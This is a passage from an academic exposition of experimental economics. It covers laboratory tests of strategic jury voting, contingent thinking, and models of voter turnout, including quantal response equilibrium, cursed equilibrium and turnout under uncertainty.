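The last two rows are out of order because jurors in the unanimous juries of six made the costlier error more often. The gap in cost is even wider if we count only pivotal votes, where the wrong vote cost 19 points in juries of six and 6 in juries of three. Eyster and Rabin note that cursedness predicts the more common error.

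This counts against QRE, but not heavily. Over all four rows, the error rate falls steeply as the cost of an error rises, as QRE predicts. In the two rows that conflict with QRE, the better vote raises the chance of earning an extra 45 cents by only 2 or 3 percentage points, which is worth about one cent. QRE predicts error rates near 50 percent in both rows, and the students' rates were fairly close to that. Votes by the same student in different rounds are also not independent, so the gap between 52 and 36 percent is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent votes. A mild tendency to neglect what other votes reveal, combined with random errors, would explain the order of the error rates in juries of six but would make the fit slightly worse in juries of three.

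The UCLA results are a bigger problem for the logit version. Doubling the gap in pay should have had the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. In committees of six, members with innocent signals should then have voted to convict about 61 percent of the time, and the committees should have convicted about 16 percent of innocent defendants. The observed figures were 52 percent and 1 percent. The two experiments also differed in their students, software and instructions, so the effect of pay can't be isolated, but there is no sign that higher stakes brought voters nearer to exact equilibrium.

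### What a straw poll changes

In the rounds with a straw poll, every juror first cast a vote that didn't count, the jury saw the totals, and then everyone voted for real. Peter Coughlan pointed out in 2000 that jurors with a common goal can pool their signals this way, as the members did by talking in Goeree and Yariv's experiment. In one equilibrium they do so, and the voting rule then makes no difference. With a poll, a jury of three that must be unanimous would convict 22 percent of innocent defendants instead of 14, but acquit only 22 percent of the guilty instead of 50. With six jurors, polling would reduce both errors.

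Most students revealed their true signals in the poll, and their final votes moved towards the side it favoured. QRE fitted these rounds less well. Guarnaschelli and colleagues say that it accounts for individual votes and verdicts together only in juries that held no poll. A likely reason is that QRE predicts more mistakes when a vote is unlikely to change the verdict, as is usually the case after a one-sided poll. For example, if everyone on a majority jury reports a guilty signal in an honest poll, jurors in a logit QRE with $\lambda = 12$ would vote against the poll 11 percent of the time in a jury of three and 15 percent of the time in a jury of six, although the evidence of guilt is much stronger in the larger jury.

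In a later experiment, people behaved in nearly the opposite way. Breitmoser and Valasek (2023), in *Why Do Committees Work?*, put subjects in committees of three, gave each a signal that was right 60 percent of the time, and let them send one another a message, red or blue, before voting. Everyone earned 35 or 40 points if the committee was right, and each member also earned 10 or 15 points just for voting red. The bonus gives members a reason to leave the blue votes to others. With the larger bonus and majority rule, the messages carry no information in the exact equilibrium, and the committee always chooses red.

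The subjects instead sent mostly truthful messages, correctly expected the same of others, and tended to vote with the majority of the messages. They gave up the bonus because they greatly overestimated how likely their vote was to decide the outcome. An aversion to lying could explain the honest messages but not those votes.

Breitmoser and Valasek trace both to overreaction. People who are too sure of what a signal or message implies overestimate how much depends on telling the truth and voting accordingly. In their estimates, exact equilibrium with logit errors explains about 40 percent of behaviour, and allowing for overreaction raises this to 87 percent. But they estimated the extra parameter on the same data it explains, and their game had a bonus that the Caltech game lacked, so we don't yet know whether the same amount of overreaction would fit the Caltech polls.

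Overreaction and cursedness are easy to confuse in a secret ballot because both make jurors follow their own signals. Jurors' responses to a message from another juror can distinguish the two. Cursed jurors would underreact to the message if they don't connect it with what the sender knows, but the subjects in this experiment overreacted.

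## Whether voters reason from the case in which their vote decides

In the Caltech juries of six, students with innocent signals voted to acquit more than half the time, although voting to convict was slightly better. They may never have considered what it would mean for the other five to vote to convict. Or they may have considered it but doubted that the others were following their signals, or miscalculated the odds. We can't tell these explanations apart from the votes of a jury of people, because nearly any vote is the best choice under some belief about the other jurors.

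In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) replaced the other voters with two computers. Subjects knew exactly how the computers would vote and needed no arithmetic to find the best vote, but between 50 and 80 percent of them voted wrongly, depending on how much feedback they received.

### Two computers and a hidden ball

A jar holds ten balls, some red and some blue, and a program draws one at random. A subject and two computers vote on its colour. The subject knows how many balls of each colour are in the jar, but only the computers see the drawn ball. If it is red, both computers vote Red. If it is blue, each computer independently votes Blue with a stated probability $q$ and otherwise votes Red. The subject votes without seeing the computers' votes and earns \$2 if the majority picks the ball's colour.

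Suppose that seven of the ten balls are red and $q$ is one half. There are six possible states:

| Ball | Computers' votes | Probability | Payoff from voting Red | Payoff from voting Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Both Red | 0.70 | \$2 | \$2 |
| Red | One each | 0 | \$2 | \$0 |
| Red | Both Blue | 0 | \$0 | \$0 |
| Blue | Both Red | 0.075 | \$0 | \$0 |
| Blue | One each | 0.15 | \$0 | \$2 |
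| Blue | Both Blue | 0.075 | \$2 | \$2 |

In four of the six states, the computers agree and the subject's vote makes no difference. In the other two they split, but their rule makes a split over a red ball impossible. When they split over a blue ball, voting Blue earns \$2 and voting Red earns nothing. Blue is therefore the right vote for every mixture of balls and every $q$ in the experiment. In this example, voting Blue instead of Red raises the chance of winning from 77.5 to 92.5 percent. Someone who considers only the jar will vote Red, because the ball is red seven times in ten.

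The subjects, students at New York University, played 45 rounds with different jars and different values of $q$. The experimenters swapped the colours in some rounds so that a habit of always voting Blue would not be mistaken for reasoning. Subjects then played two more rounds, in which they also wrote advice for another player. The working paper *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa, 2012) reports that by then 79 percent of the 60 students who received no feedback were still failing, compared with 50 percent of the 58 who learned the result after every round.

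The changes in jar and rule between rounds do not explain why many students failed to vote strategically. In the online appendix to the published article, Esponda and Vespa describe a version that kept the jar and $q$ the same in every round and let students see the full history of past rounds. By round 40, 49 percent were voting strategically, about the same as when the jar and the rule changed.

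Most of the students who failed consistently voted either for the more common colour in the jar or for the colour that each computer was more likely to choose, which Esponda and Vespa call conforming. Both habits lead to a Red vote when most of the balls are red. Of the 79 students who had not become strategic by round 40, 67 voted as these habits predict in at least nine tenths of the rounds in which both predict the same vote.

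Random error can't explain this, because players in a regular quantal response equilibrium choose the worse of two options less than half the time. These students almost always chose it when most of the balls were red. Cursed equilibrium, in which voters underestimate the link between other people's votes and their information, predicts the first habit. When seven balls are red, a voter with $\chi$ above 0.71 votes Red. But it doesn't predict conforming, because a cursed voter's choice depends on the jar, not on $q$.

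### Events that have not happened

Esponda and Vespa gave another 58 students the same problem but showed them the computers' votes first. A student who saw the computers split only had to realise that this can't happen with a red ball, and just 22 percent failed. Ward (2019), in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, gives slightly different rates from those in the published article, 24 percent with visible votes and 78 percent for blind voting without feedback.

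These 58 students then wrote advice for someone who would have to vote without seeing the other votes, and 79 percent of them recommended at least one wrong vote. The working paper's introduction gives this as the failure rate among students who had succeeded when the votes were visible, but its results section counts all 58. Everyone who gave correct advice had succeeded earlier, so about three quarters of the successful students failed when the votes were hidden. Most people can work out what a split implies once they see one, but few think of it in advance.

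Hints helped very little. Even students who understood the separate facts did not combine them. The experimenters asked the students who were voting blind how likely the ball was to be blue if the computers split. Half of the 76 who were still failing answered correctly, but only one of the 76 then began to vote correctly. Next they asked whether the student's vote could change the result if the ball was red. Of the 76, 62 answered correctly and five improved.

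A written explanation of why Blue is right helped more, reducing the failure rate from 72 to 43 percent among students without feedback and from 48 to 38 percent among those with it. In the next round, which repeated the example in the explanation, three quarters of all the students answered correctly, but many of them went wrong again when the colours were swapped.

The gap between blind and visible voting might also arise because blind votes are worth less. When students see a split, their vote is certain to decide whether they earn \$2. A blind vote in the example above is worth only 30 cents on average, so students may not have bothered to think. But in a further 45 rounds, the students who had seen the votes recommended a vote to another player, usually for the case in which the computers split. The recommendation took effect only if that case arose, so it was worth about as little as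 a blind vote, and about 80 percent still learned to choose correctly. This also suggests that people don't need to see a split, and that pointing them to that case may be enough.

The results help to choose between two theories that extend cursed equilibrium to votes cast in sequence. Cohen and Li's version, in which people neglect only what they have to imagine, predicts the improvement with visible votes. In Fong and colleagues' version, a voter who sees both votes at once neglects them as much as a voter who sees neither, so for a given $\chi$ both cast the same vote.

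A third version of the experiment is a problem for every cursed theory. The computers don't see the ball, and the subject wins \$2 if at least one of the three votes matches its colour. Computer 1 votes Red with probability $q$. If it votes Red, Computer 2 also votes Red with probability $q$, and if it votes Blue, Computer 2 always votes Red. At least one computer therefore always votes Red, so a subject who votes Blue is certain to win.

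About 65 percent of the 61 students failed to vote this way consistently. The rate fell to 53 percent in the advice rounds, largely because a few students chose correctly for the wrong reasons. The computers' votes contain no information about the ball for a cursed voter to neglect, so such a voter should get this right. The failure therefore appears whenever the best choice depends on working through cases that haven't happened, not only when voters misjudge what other people know.

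### Juries in which people seem to reason

Ward suspected that the computers' behaviour had confused people, because it is odd for a computer to vote Red after seeing a blue ball. Ward's own experiment was closer to the Caltech jury. In groups of five, 220 Columbia students each drew a ball that matched the colour of their jar 70 percent of the time. They earned 25 cents whenever the group chose the right jar, and played each of several games for 15 rounds with feedback.

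In the main game, the group chose the red jar only if all five members voted for it. Students who had drawn a blue ball voted red 48 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent in equilibrium. Ward then replaced the other four members with computers that voted for the colour of the balls they drew. A student's vote then mattered only if all four computers had drawn red, and in that case the jar was red with probability 0.93 even if the student's own ball was blue, so the best plan was to vote red every time. Over all 15 rounds, 39 percent of the students did so. Among students who had already played another game with the unanimity rule, 62 percent did so in the last seven rounds.

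In another game, students could either draw a ball and have the program cast their vote for its colour, or give up the ball and choose their own vote. In every round, 53 percent of the students gave up the ball and voted red. Many of them therefore saw that their own evidence wasn't worth having.

Ward then reversed the computers, so that each voted against the colour of its own ball. Four red votes now implied four blue balls, and the best plan was to vote blue every time. The odds and the stakes were the same as before, but only 14 percent of students voted blue in all 15 rounds, and 25 percent did so in all of the last seven. Of the 111 students who had always voted red once they had experience, 30 also voted red in all of the last seven rounds of this game, where that was the worst possible plan.

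Those 30 students may have got the earlier games right without reasoning from the case in which their vote decides. Under unanimity, a single blue vote decides the outcome. Ward suggests, as do Esponda and Vespa, that people who dislike being solely responsible may therefore vote red. Ward also suggests that others may take the rule as a hint that most of the group will vote red. Some of the 30 may have voted red out of habit, since they had played many rounds in which red was right.

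In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) tested strategic voting without telling participants the odds. One member of each group answered a maths or logic problem, and five others had five minutes to evaluate the answer before voting to approve or reject it. Each voter earned 5 euros if the group approved a correct answer or rejected a wrong one, and 2 euros otherwise. Some groups needed a majority to approve the answer, and others needed all five votes. The 228 students played only once, so they couldn't learn from experience.

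A strategic voter needs stronger doubts to reject an answer under unanimity than under majority rule, for the same reason as a juror deciding whether to acquit. As predicted, people approved more often under unanimity. Li and Suzuki also predicted that rejections would more often be correct under unanimity, provided that people's confidence reflected their ability. This was true for the maths problem, a long multiplication where people could tell whether they had finished, but not for the logic problem, where many were confident and wrong.

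Li and Suzuki conclude that people can reason about the decisive case even without stated odds. But anything that makes people less willing to reject under unanimity would produce both results. If voters dislike overruling four others, for example, only those with the strongest doubts will reject, and where confidence reflects ability, their rejections will more often be correct. The experiment shows that the voting rule affects how people vote, but it doesn't establish the reason.

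Knowing that a vote is decisive can also change what people want. Diag Davenport and Yuji Winet reported in 2022 that jury votes in Louisiana court records jumped at the threshold between no verdict and conviction. In their experiments, people were more likely to vote to punish someone when their vote could decide the outcome, apparently to keep the group from ending without a decision. These voters respond to being pivotal without inferring anything about guilt. Experiments in which computers replace the other voters largely avoid this problem, because the subject has no group to let down.

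### Whether the evidence conflicts

Both sets of experiments suggest that roughly half of people with practice find the right vote, so they contradict each other less than they appear to. With feedback, half of Esponda and Vespa's students learned to vote strategically. In Ward's game with computers that voted according to their own balls, the share was 39 percent over all rounds and 62 percent among experienced students.

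That is enough to make the average vote in a jury experiment look strategic, because strategic jurors can compensate for some who always follow their own signal, as in the earlier example with cursed jurors. If half of all jurors are of each kind, the strategic ones compensate fully in a jury of three but not in juries of five or more. The table compares this mixture with four experiments that used the unanimity rule and signals with 70 percent accuracy. It gives the percentage of jurors with innocent signals (or their equivalent) who vote to convict. The figures for juries of nine come from Goeree and Yariv's experiment, as Ward reports them.

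| Jury size | Exact equilibrium | Half of jurors follow their signal | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 31 | 36 |
| 5 | 58 | 50 | 48 |
| 6 | 65 | 50 | 48 |
| 9 | 77 | 50 | 39 |

The observed rate doesn't keep rising with jury size as the equilibrium rate does. A mixture would explain this, but the share of one half is a guess made after seeing these results, and fitting the nine-person juries would take a lower share.

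Ward's data on individuals are better evidence for a mixture. Among the 110 students who played the game with signal-following computers after some experience, 68 always voted red in the last seven rounds and 29 always voted the color of their ball. One student voted red on every red ball but varied their vote on blue ones, and the other 12 sometimes voted blue after drawing a red ball, which is never right. If all students had the same precision $\lambda$, as in the simplest quantal response models, many more would have varied their votes. The data fit better with systematic misreading by some people and careful reasoning or luck by others.

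It is harder to say how many of the successful students understood the problem. Everyone whose votes Esponda and Vespa classed as strategic also gave a correct explanation in their written advice, but Ward's reversed game suggests that some of the successes there were shallower. Showing students the four computers' votes in the reversed game before they voted could test this. If most then voted blue, they could interpret strange voters and had trouble only imagining the decisive case. If they still voted red, their earlier success probably came from habit or the voting rule.

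### What helps people find the decisive case

*Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* (Esponda and Vespa, 2023) later simplified the voting problem and raised the stakes. A ball is drawn from a jar of seven white balls and three black ones. If it is white, both computers vote White, and if it is black, they split. The subject earns \$5 if the majority is right. Voting Black always wins, while voting White wins only 70 percent of the time. *Cognitive Limitations* (Niederle and Vespa, 2023) reports that about 15 percent of participants voted Black. The rest gave up a certain \$5 for a 70 percent chance of it, so small stakes do not explain the mistake well.

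Other participants faced the same problem in a different form. The experimenters told them that if the computers agreed, the computers' colour would win, and asked how they wanted to vote if the computers disagreed. Participants still had to choose before they knew whether the computers agreed. In this form, 54 percent chose correctly.

Esponda and Vespa then tested which part of the new wording helped. They told another group that their vote mattered only if the computers disagreed, but didn't ask them to choose for that case. The improvement was not statistically significant. Only 71 people took part in these sessions, which also covered a second problem, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. But the result agrees with the earlier hints, which students often understood without changing their votes. It seems that people have to decide as if the case had arisen, and that knowing no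 other case matters isn't enough.

Niederle and Vespa define a failure of contingent thinking as choosing well when the problem directs people to the relevant cases and badly when it doesn't. By that definition, about 40 percent of participants in the voting problem fail at contingent thinking. The 46 percent who chose wrongly even with the new wording have some other difficulty, perhaps with the inference itself.

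The remedy depends on which cases people overlook. Niederle and Vespa describe an experiment in which a buyer makes an offer for a company worth either 20 or 120, with equal probability. The seller accepts any offer that is at least the company's value, and the buyer can then raise that value by half. An offer of 120 gains 60 if the company is valuable and loses 90 if it isn't. An offer of 20 gains 10 or nothing, so it is the better choice for anyone who doesn't enjoy risk. About 20 percent of people chose well, and many of the others thought only about the gain of 60. The success rate more than doubled when there were two companies, one of each value, and the buyer made a single offer that applied to both. These buyers thought about too few cases, whereas voters in a jury think about too many, including those in which their vote is irrelevant.

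Some hypothetical evidence also seems harder to use than the rest. Aina, Amelio and Bruett found that people treat a signal they only imagine as less informative than it is. Participants had more trouble with asymmetric signals, which make it harder to compare the possible cases. The computers' votes in Esponda and Vespa's first experiment were asymmetric, since they were always correct when the ball was red but not always when it was blue. This may be one reason so few students succeeded there without feedback.

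Practice also helps people consider the decisive case, but the skill may not carry over to other problems. In Ward's experiment, students who had learned to vote red in one game under the unanimity rule started the next game at about the level they had reached. The same students also played 15 rounds of a bidding game similar to the company problem, where the decisive case is the one in which the offer succeeds. Those who voted well did not bid noticeably better.

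## How many people vote

Voters in the turnout game already know which side they prefer, so they have nothing to infer from other people's votes. They only need to judge how likely their vote is to be decisive and compare that with the cost of voting. Exact equilibrium still looks weakest here, because it predicts that almost nobody votes in a large election if voting is costly, while more than half of eligible voters turn out in American presidential elections.

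Voters may not reason as the theory assumes, or they may have motives it leaves out, such as a sense of duty. Laboratory elections remove many of these motives and let the experimenter set the costs.

### Levine and Palfrey's experiment

In *The Paradox of Voter Participation*, Levine and Palfrey (2007) ran elections at UCLA with 3, 9, 27 or 51 voters. Before each election, the computer divided the students at random into a smaller and a larger party. The larger party had one extra member in "toss-up" elections and twice as many members in "landslide" elections. Each member of a party received 1 for a win, one half for a tie and nothing for a loss. Everyone knew the size of both parties, and each student privately learned their own cost of voting before choosing whether to vote or abstain. That cost was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.55.

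In the exact equilibrium, students vote if their cost is below half the chance of being pivotal. The table compares turnout in this equilibrium with observed turnout and with turnout in a logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE). The QRE uses Levine and Palfrey's estimate of precision, $\lambda = 7$. Each cell gives the smaller party's turnout, then the larger party's, in percent.

| Smaller and larger party | Exact equilibrium | QRE, λ = 7 | Observed |
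|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 41 / 37 | 42 / 39 | 44 / 40 |
| 4 and 5 | 46 / 45 | 47 / 46 | 48 / 45 |
| 9 and 18 | 27 / 23 | 30 / 27 | 38 / 28 |
| 13 and 14 | 30 / 30 | 35 / 34 | 39 / 36 |
| 17 and 34 | 21 / 17 | 24 / 23 | 33 / 27 |
| 25 and 26 | 24 / 24 | 30 / 30 | 39 / 36 |

The theory predicts three effects, and all three appeared. Turnout was lower in larger electorates (the size effect), although in toss-up elections it did not fall when the electorate grew from 27 to 51 voters. Turnout in both parties was higher in toss-ups than in landslides (the competition effect). It was also higher in the smaller party than in the larger one (the underdog effect), because the smaller party's members are less tempted to leave the voting to others.

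The equilibrium predicted turnout less accurately. With nine voters, its predictions were never off by more than three percentage points. With 51 voters in a toss-up, turnout was more than one and a half times the prediction. With only three voters, turnout was lower than predicted. In equilibrium, the two members of the larger party should each have voted 64 percent of the time, but they voted much less often.

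### Why noise pulls turnout toward one half

Goeree and Holt give a general argument that covers both deviations. Suppose that each person chooses whether to take part in something, and let $\Delta(p)$ be the gain from taking part, net of its cost, when everyone else takes part with probability $p$. A logit QRE solves

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\lambda\,\Delta(p).$$

Suppose the gain from voting falls as more people vote and reaches zero at a Nash probability $p^*$ below one half. If everyone voted with probability $p^*$, noisy players would be indifferent and would vote half the time, which is more than $p^*$, so $p^*$ is not a QRE. If everyone voted half the time, the gain would be negative, and noisy players would vote less than half the time. The QRE must therefore lie between $p^*$ and one half. If $p^*$ is above one half, the QRE lies between one half and $p^*$ by the same reasoning.

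The argument holds for any noise that affects both options equally, so no value of $\lambda$ could explain people taking part less often than a Nash prediction below one half. Goeree and Holt find good support for the argument in an experiment by James Sundali, Amnon Rapoport and Darryl Seale (1995), where groups of 20 people chose whether to enter a market that became less profitable as more people entered. Participants entered more often than the Nash prediction when it was low and less often when it was high.

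The same thing happens in the toss-up with 51 voters. In the exact equilibrium a vote is worth about 0.13, so only students with costs below 0.13 vote. With $\lambda = 7$, a student with a cost of 0.05 votes 64 percent of the time, and one with a cost of 0.40 votes 13 percent of the time. Far more students have costs above 0.13 than below, so mistaken votes outnumber mistaken abstentions, and turnout would be 31 percent if a vote were still worth 0.13. The extra votes make each vote slightly less likely to matter, which lowers turnout to 30 percent.

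With three voters, most costs lie below the larger party's cutoff of 0.35, so errors produce more mistaken abstentions than mistaken votes, and the party's turnout falls from 64 to 62 percent. These errors make the vote of the smaller party's only member more valuable, so that member's turnout rises from 54 to 55 percent. The students deviated in the same directions.

Noise explains only part of the excess turnout, however. In the toss-up with 51 voters, the QRE accounts for less than half of it.

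Goeree and Holt also apply their argument to an earlier experiment by Arthur Schram and Joep Sonnemans (1996). Two groups of six students competed for a prize worth 2.5 to each member of the winning group, and each student who voted paid 1. In a Nash equilibrium where all the students vote with the same probability, that probability is 5 or 95 percent. Actual turnout started between 30 and 50 percent and settled between 20 and 30 percent. A logit QRE gives 37 percent if $\lambda$ is 1.25 and 28 percent if it is 2.5, which fits the decline in turnout if practice reduced the students' errors.

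Goeree and Holt chose these values to suit the data, so the match illustrates their model but doesn't test it. Their account of a second treatment is more impressive. When Schram and Sonnemans paid each group in proportion to its share of the vote, turnout started lower than under majority rule but ended at about the same level. The Nash equilibria don't explain this. In a QRE, the size of the gain from voting affects turnout even when the gain isn't zero, and with these payoffs the gain was about the same under both rules when a quarter of the students voted.

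### From the laboratory to a national election

Levine and Palfrey argue that logit QRE can also account for substantial turnout in very large elections. When the chance of being pivotal is practically zero, the net gain from voting is $-c$, where $c$ is the cost of voting as a share of the benefit of winning, and turnout is $1/(1+e^{\lambda c})$. If winning is worth 100 times the cost of voting and $\lambda$ is 7, turnout is 48 percent.

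This is close to American turnout, but the explanation is unconvincing. If voting costs \$10 and winning is worth \$1,000, the formula predicts that 48 percent of people would give up \$10 and get nothing for it, which is hard to describe as a mistake. The prediction makes more sense if the noise stands for private reasons to vote or stay at home. But these would need a standard deviation of about \$260, so they would determine turnout almost entirely.

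Noise also can't raise turnout above one half in a very large election if voting has a positive cost for everyone. Turnout in Taiwan's presidential elections from 1996 to 2012 was between 74 and 83 percent. A logit QRE could match that only if most people had a positive reason to vote, such as a sense of duty.

### A replication with higher turnout

Turnout can exceed one half in the laboratory too. Kuo and Wang (2013), in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, repeated the elections with nine voters at National Taiwan University. Before learning their actual cost of voting, the 108 students each named the highest cost at which they would vote, and the computer then voted or abstained for them. The researchers could therefore see how each student's cutoff changed from round to round.

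The competition and underdog effects appeared again, but in three of the four groups in the table, turnout averaged more than 50 percent and was significantly above the exact equilibrium. In the last column, the smaller party gets an extra reward when it wins or ties.

| Election and party | Exact equilibrium | Observed | QRE, λ = 5.98 | QRE with extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landslide, smaller party | 41 | 52 | 42 | 52 |
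| Landslide, larger party | 37 | 42 | 40 | 42 |
| Toss-up, smaller party | 46 | 59 | 47 | 56 |
| Toss-up, larger party | 45 | 52 | 47 | 48 |

QRE can't produce the toss-up results without the extra reward. If everyone voted half the time, each vote would be decisive 49 percent of the time and so worth about 0.25. The average cost of voting was 0.275, so students who chose noisily would vote less than half the time.

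Kuo and Wang added the reward for an underdog's success because the students reacted differently to success in the two roles. After winning or tying in the smaller party, they raised their cutoff for that role by about 4.4 points, on a scale where a win is worth 100. After winning or tying in the larger party, they hardly changed their cutoff for that role. The estimated reward is 16.7 points. Adding it greatly improves the fit, but Kuo and Wang estimated it from the same data that led them to add it, so a new experiment would be a better test.

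The unusual method may have contributed to the high turnout. Turnout was still above equilibrium in four practice sessions where students saw their costs before deciding, but four sessions are too few to settle the question. Students raised their cutoffs by about 3.5 points after casting a decisive vote, and the cutoffs rose slightly over time, away from equilibrium. They seem to have been reacting to recent events as well as calculating the odds.

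### Testing models by hiding the costs

An extra motive will improve the fit of almost any model, so a good fit is weak evidence for the motive. Merlo and Palfrey devised a harder test, which they call concealed parameter recovery. They took Levine and Palfrey's data for 9, 27 and 51 voters, which include 30,900 individual decisions, and pretended not to know that the highest possible cost was 0.55. They estimated it separately under four models, each with logit errors:

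- In the instrumental model, voters care only about their own payoff.
- In the altruistic model, they also put some weight on the payoffs of their party's other members.
- In the expressive model, they get a fixed benefit from the act of voting.
- In the ethical model, they follow the cost cutoff that would be best for their party if all its members used it.

All four models reproduced average turnout almost equally well, so the usual measure of fit didn't distinguish between them, but their estimated costs did. Merlo and Palfrey also calculated how much each voter would have to be paid, under each model, to raise turnout from 37 to 47 percent.

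| Model | Estimated highest cost (true value 0.55) | Standard error | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Altruistic | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Expressive | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Ethical | 5.90 | 0.22 | 1.43 |

The ethical model predicts too much turnout because its voters count the benefit to their whole party. It can explain the modest turnout only by assuming that voting cost ten times as much as it did. A government that relied on this model would pay far too much, since 1.43 is more than the value of winning.

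The altruistic model's success is less informative than it looks because the model is almost the same as the instrumental one. Its estimated weight on other people's payoffs is 0.004, which is not significantly different from zero. The expressive model's estimate is imprecise because the model can't distinguish between high costs offset by a benefit from voting and low costs without that benefit.

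If turnout depended only on costs, the instrumental model would require a payment of 0.06. The required payment is about twice that, because each additional voter makes everyone else's vote less likely to affect the outcome, which discourages them from voting.

Merlo and Palfrey estimated $\lambda$ at about 4, compared with Levine and Palfrey's 7. Levine and Palfrey used each student's actual cost of voting, so their estimate depends partly on how sharply individuals responded to that cost. Merlo and Palfrey had to estimate $\lambda$ from turnout alone. The students apparently responded to their own costs more precisely than the high turnout in large electorates would suggest, so something besides random error probably raised turnout.

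The test is also a poor guide to loyalty in real parties, because the students were assigned at random to groups that lasted for one election. Stephen Coate, Michael Conlin and Andrea Moro (2008) studied local referenda on alcohol sales in Texas. The instrumental model predicted turnout well but predicted closer results than actually occurred, while an ethical model reproduced most features of the data.

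### Voters who repeat what satisfied them

Jonathan Bendor, Daniel Diermeier and Michael Ting dropped beliefs about being pivotal in *A Behavioral Model of Turnout* (2003). Each citizen votes with some probability and has a payoff that they regard as good enough, which moves toward the payoffs they have recently received. If their payoff from the last election was good enough, they become more likely to repeat what they did, and otherwise less likely. Citizens don't consider their chance of being pivotal, so a large electorate doesn't discourage them from voting. In simulations, turnout is close to one half even when voting is costly.

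A simplified version shows where the half comes from. Suppose that winning always satisfies people and losing never does. When people adjust at rate $r$, a citizen's probability of voting rises by $r(1-p)$ after a satisfying vote or a disappointing abstention, and falls by $rp$ after a disappointing vote or a satisfying abstention. On the winning side the average change is

$$p\,r(1-p)-(1-p)\,rp=0,$$

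and on the losing side it is

$$(1-p)\,r(1-p)-p\,rp=r(1-2p).$$

Losers therefore drift toward voting half the time, and winners don't drift in either direction on average. The adjustment rule pulls turnout toward one half whatever the size of the electorate, as noise does in a QRE. James Fowler made this objection in 2006 and added that citizens who follow the rule vote in some elections and skip others, while many real people vote almost every time or almost never. He showed that a rule without the built-in pull can produce such habits.

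### Voters who overrate their influence

Meir and Ghalme keep the assumption that people vote when the cost is below their chance of being pivotal, but let them misjudge that chance. A voter's estimate depends on the expected number of voters $n$ and the expected margin $m$ as a share of the votes. If the estimate, like the true chance, falls to zero as $n$ grows even when a tie is expected, only people with no cost of voting turn out in the limit.

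Turnout can stay substantial in large electorates if people's estimates of their chance of deciding the election satisfy a condition called weakly vanishing pivotality. Under this condition, the perceived chance falls to zero as the electorate grows when people expect a fixed margin above zero, but never falls below some positive level $q$ when they expect an exact tie.

Suppose that 60 percent of citizens prefer A and 40 percent prefer B, and that a quarter of B's supporters have no cost of voting. Everyone else's costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, measured as a share of the benefit of winning. If people vote when their cost is below $c$, then $0.6c$ of the population votes for A and $0.1 + 0.3c$ votes for B. The two are equal when $c$ is one third, and turnout is then 40 percent.

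If $q$ is above one third, a large electorate has a stable equilibrium just above this point, with A slightly ahead. If a few more people vote, A's lead grows, people feel less influential, and some drop out. If a few people stop voting, the race tightens and others return. A second equilibrium, just below the point with B slightly ahead, is unstable. In a third, only B's costless supporters vote, and B wins despite being less popular.

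A's chance of winning in the stable equilibrium depends on whether A's lead is large compared with random variation in the vote. The lead is $mn$ votes and its standard deviation is about $\sqrt n$, so the comparison comes down to $m\sqrt n$. One of Meir and Ghalme's examples sets the perceived chance to $m^{-\alpha}n^{-\beta}$, capped at $q$. In equilibrium this must be close to one third, so

$$m\sqrt n \approx 3^{1/\alpha}\,n^{1/2-\beta/\alpha}.$$

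If $\alpha$ is greater than $2\beta$, the lead grows relative to the random variation and A wins almost surely in a large electorate. If $\alpha$ is less than $2\beta$, the election approaches a coin toss. If $\alpha$ equals $2\beta$, A's chance of winning approaches a value between one half and one, which is 99.9 percent when $\alpha = 1$. Meir and Ghalme reverse the first two conditions in their summary, but their own result on how fast the equilibrium converges implies the version given here.

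The better candidate can therefore win reliably even though everyone overrates their influence, as long as people don't stop voting too quickly when one side pulls ahead. But voters must overrate their influence enormously. In an electorate of a million with an expected dead heat, the true chance of being pivotal is about 0.0008, while in this example people act as if it were one third.

### Uncertainty about the candidates' popularity

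Some theories explain high turnout without assuming that voters make mistakes. In *A Theory of Voter Turnout*, David Myatt assumes that voters don't know exactly how popular the candidates are. The standard model assumes they do, so an expected margin of even two points makes a tie almost impossible. If the margin is uncertain, a tie is still unlikely but more probable than in the standard model.

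Let $f(x)$ be the probability density that voters assign to candidate A having a share $x$ of the support among $N$ citizens. If A's supporters vote at rate $t_A$ and B's at rate $t_B$, one vote raises its side's chance of winning by about

$$\frac{f(x^*)}{N\,(t_A+t_B)},$$

where $x^*$ is the share at which the two sides would tie. This falls only in proportion to one over $N$. In an electorate of a million where everyone votes, suppose that A's expected share is 51 percent with a standard deviation of two points. One vote then changes the result with a probability of about one in 110,000, compared with around $10^{-90}$ if the 51 percent were certain.

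In the simplest version, all voters have the same cost, equal to a fraction $k$ of the benefit of winning. Both sides can be indifferent about voting only if the expected result is a tie, so the less popular side's higher turnout exactly makes up for its smaller numbers. If $\bar x$ is A's expected share, total turnout is

$$\frac{2\,\bar x(1-\bar x)\,f(\bar x)}{N\,k}.$$

With 100,000 citizens, an expected share of 55 percent and a standard deviation of two points, turnout is 49 percent if winning is worth 5,000 times the cost of voting. If voting costs \$10, winning must be worth \$50,000 to each voter. Few people have that much personally at stake, but a mildly altruistic voter might value winning that highly, because \$50,000 is only 50 cents per citizen. An altruist's benefit also grows with the electorate, which offsets the falling chance of being pivotal. *Altruism and Voting* develops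 such a model, in which turnout stays high in arbitrarily large electorates even if voters feel no duty to vote.

This explanation does not assume bounded rationality, and it accounts for large elections better than random error does. Its weak point is that it predicts a tie on average, although many elections have clear favourites who win. The prediction is weaker if voting costs differ between people, because higher turnout among the underdog's supporters then offsets only part of the favourite's lead.

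### Observations that would tell the theories apart

Uncertainty about popularity can't explain the high turnout in Levine and Palfrey's larger elections, because their students knew how many supporters each side had. Random errors could explain it, and so could students overestimating their influence. In the toss-up with 51 voters, students who made no random errors would have voted at the observed rate if they had thought their vote was decisive about 41 percent of the time, when the true figure was 23 percent.

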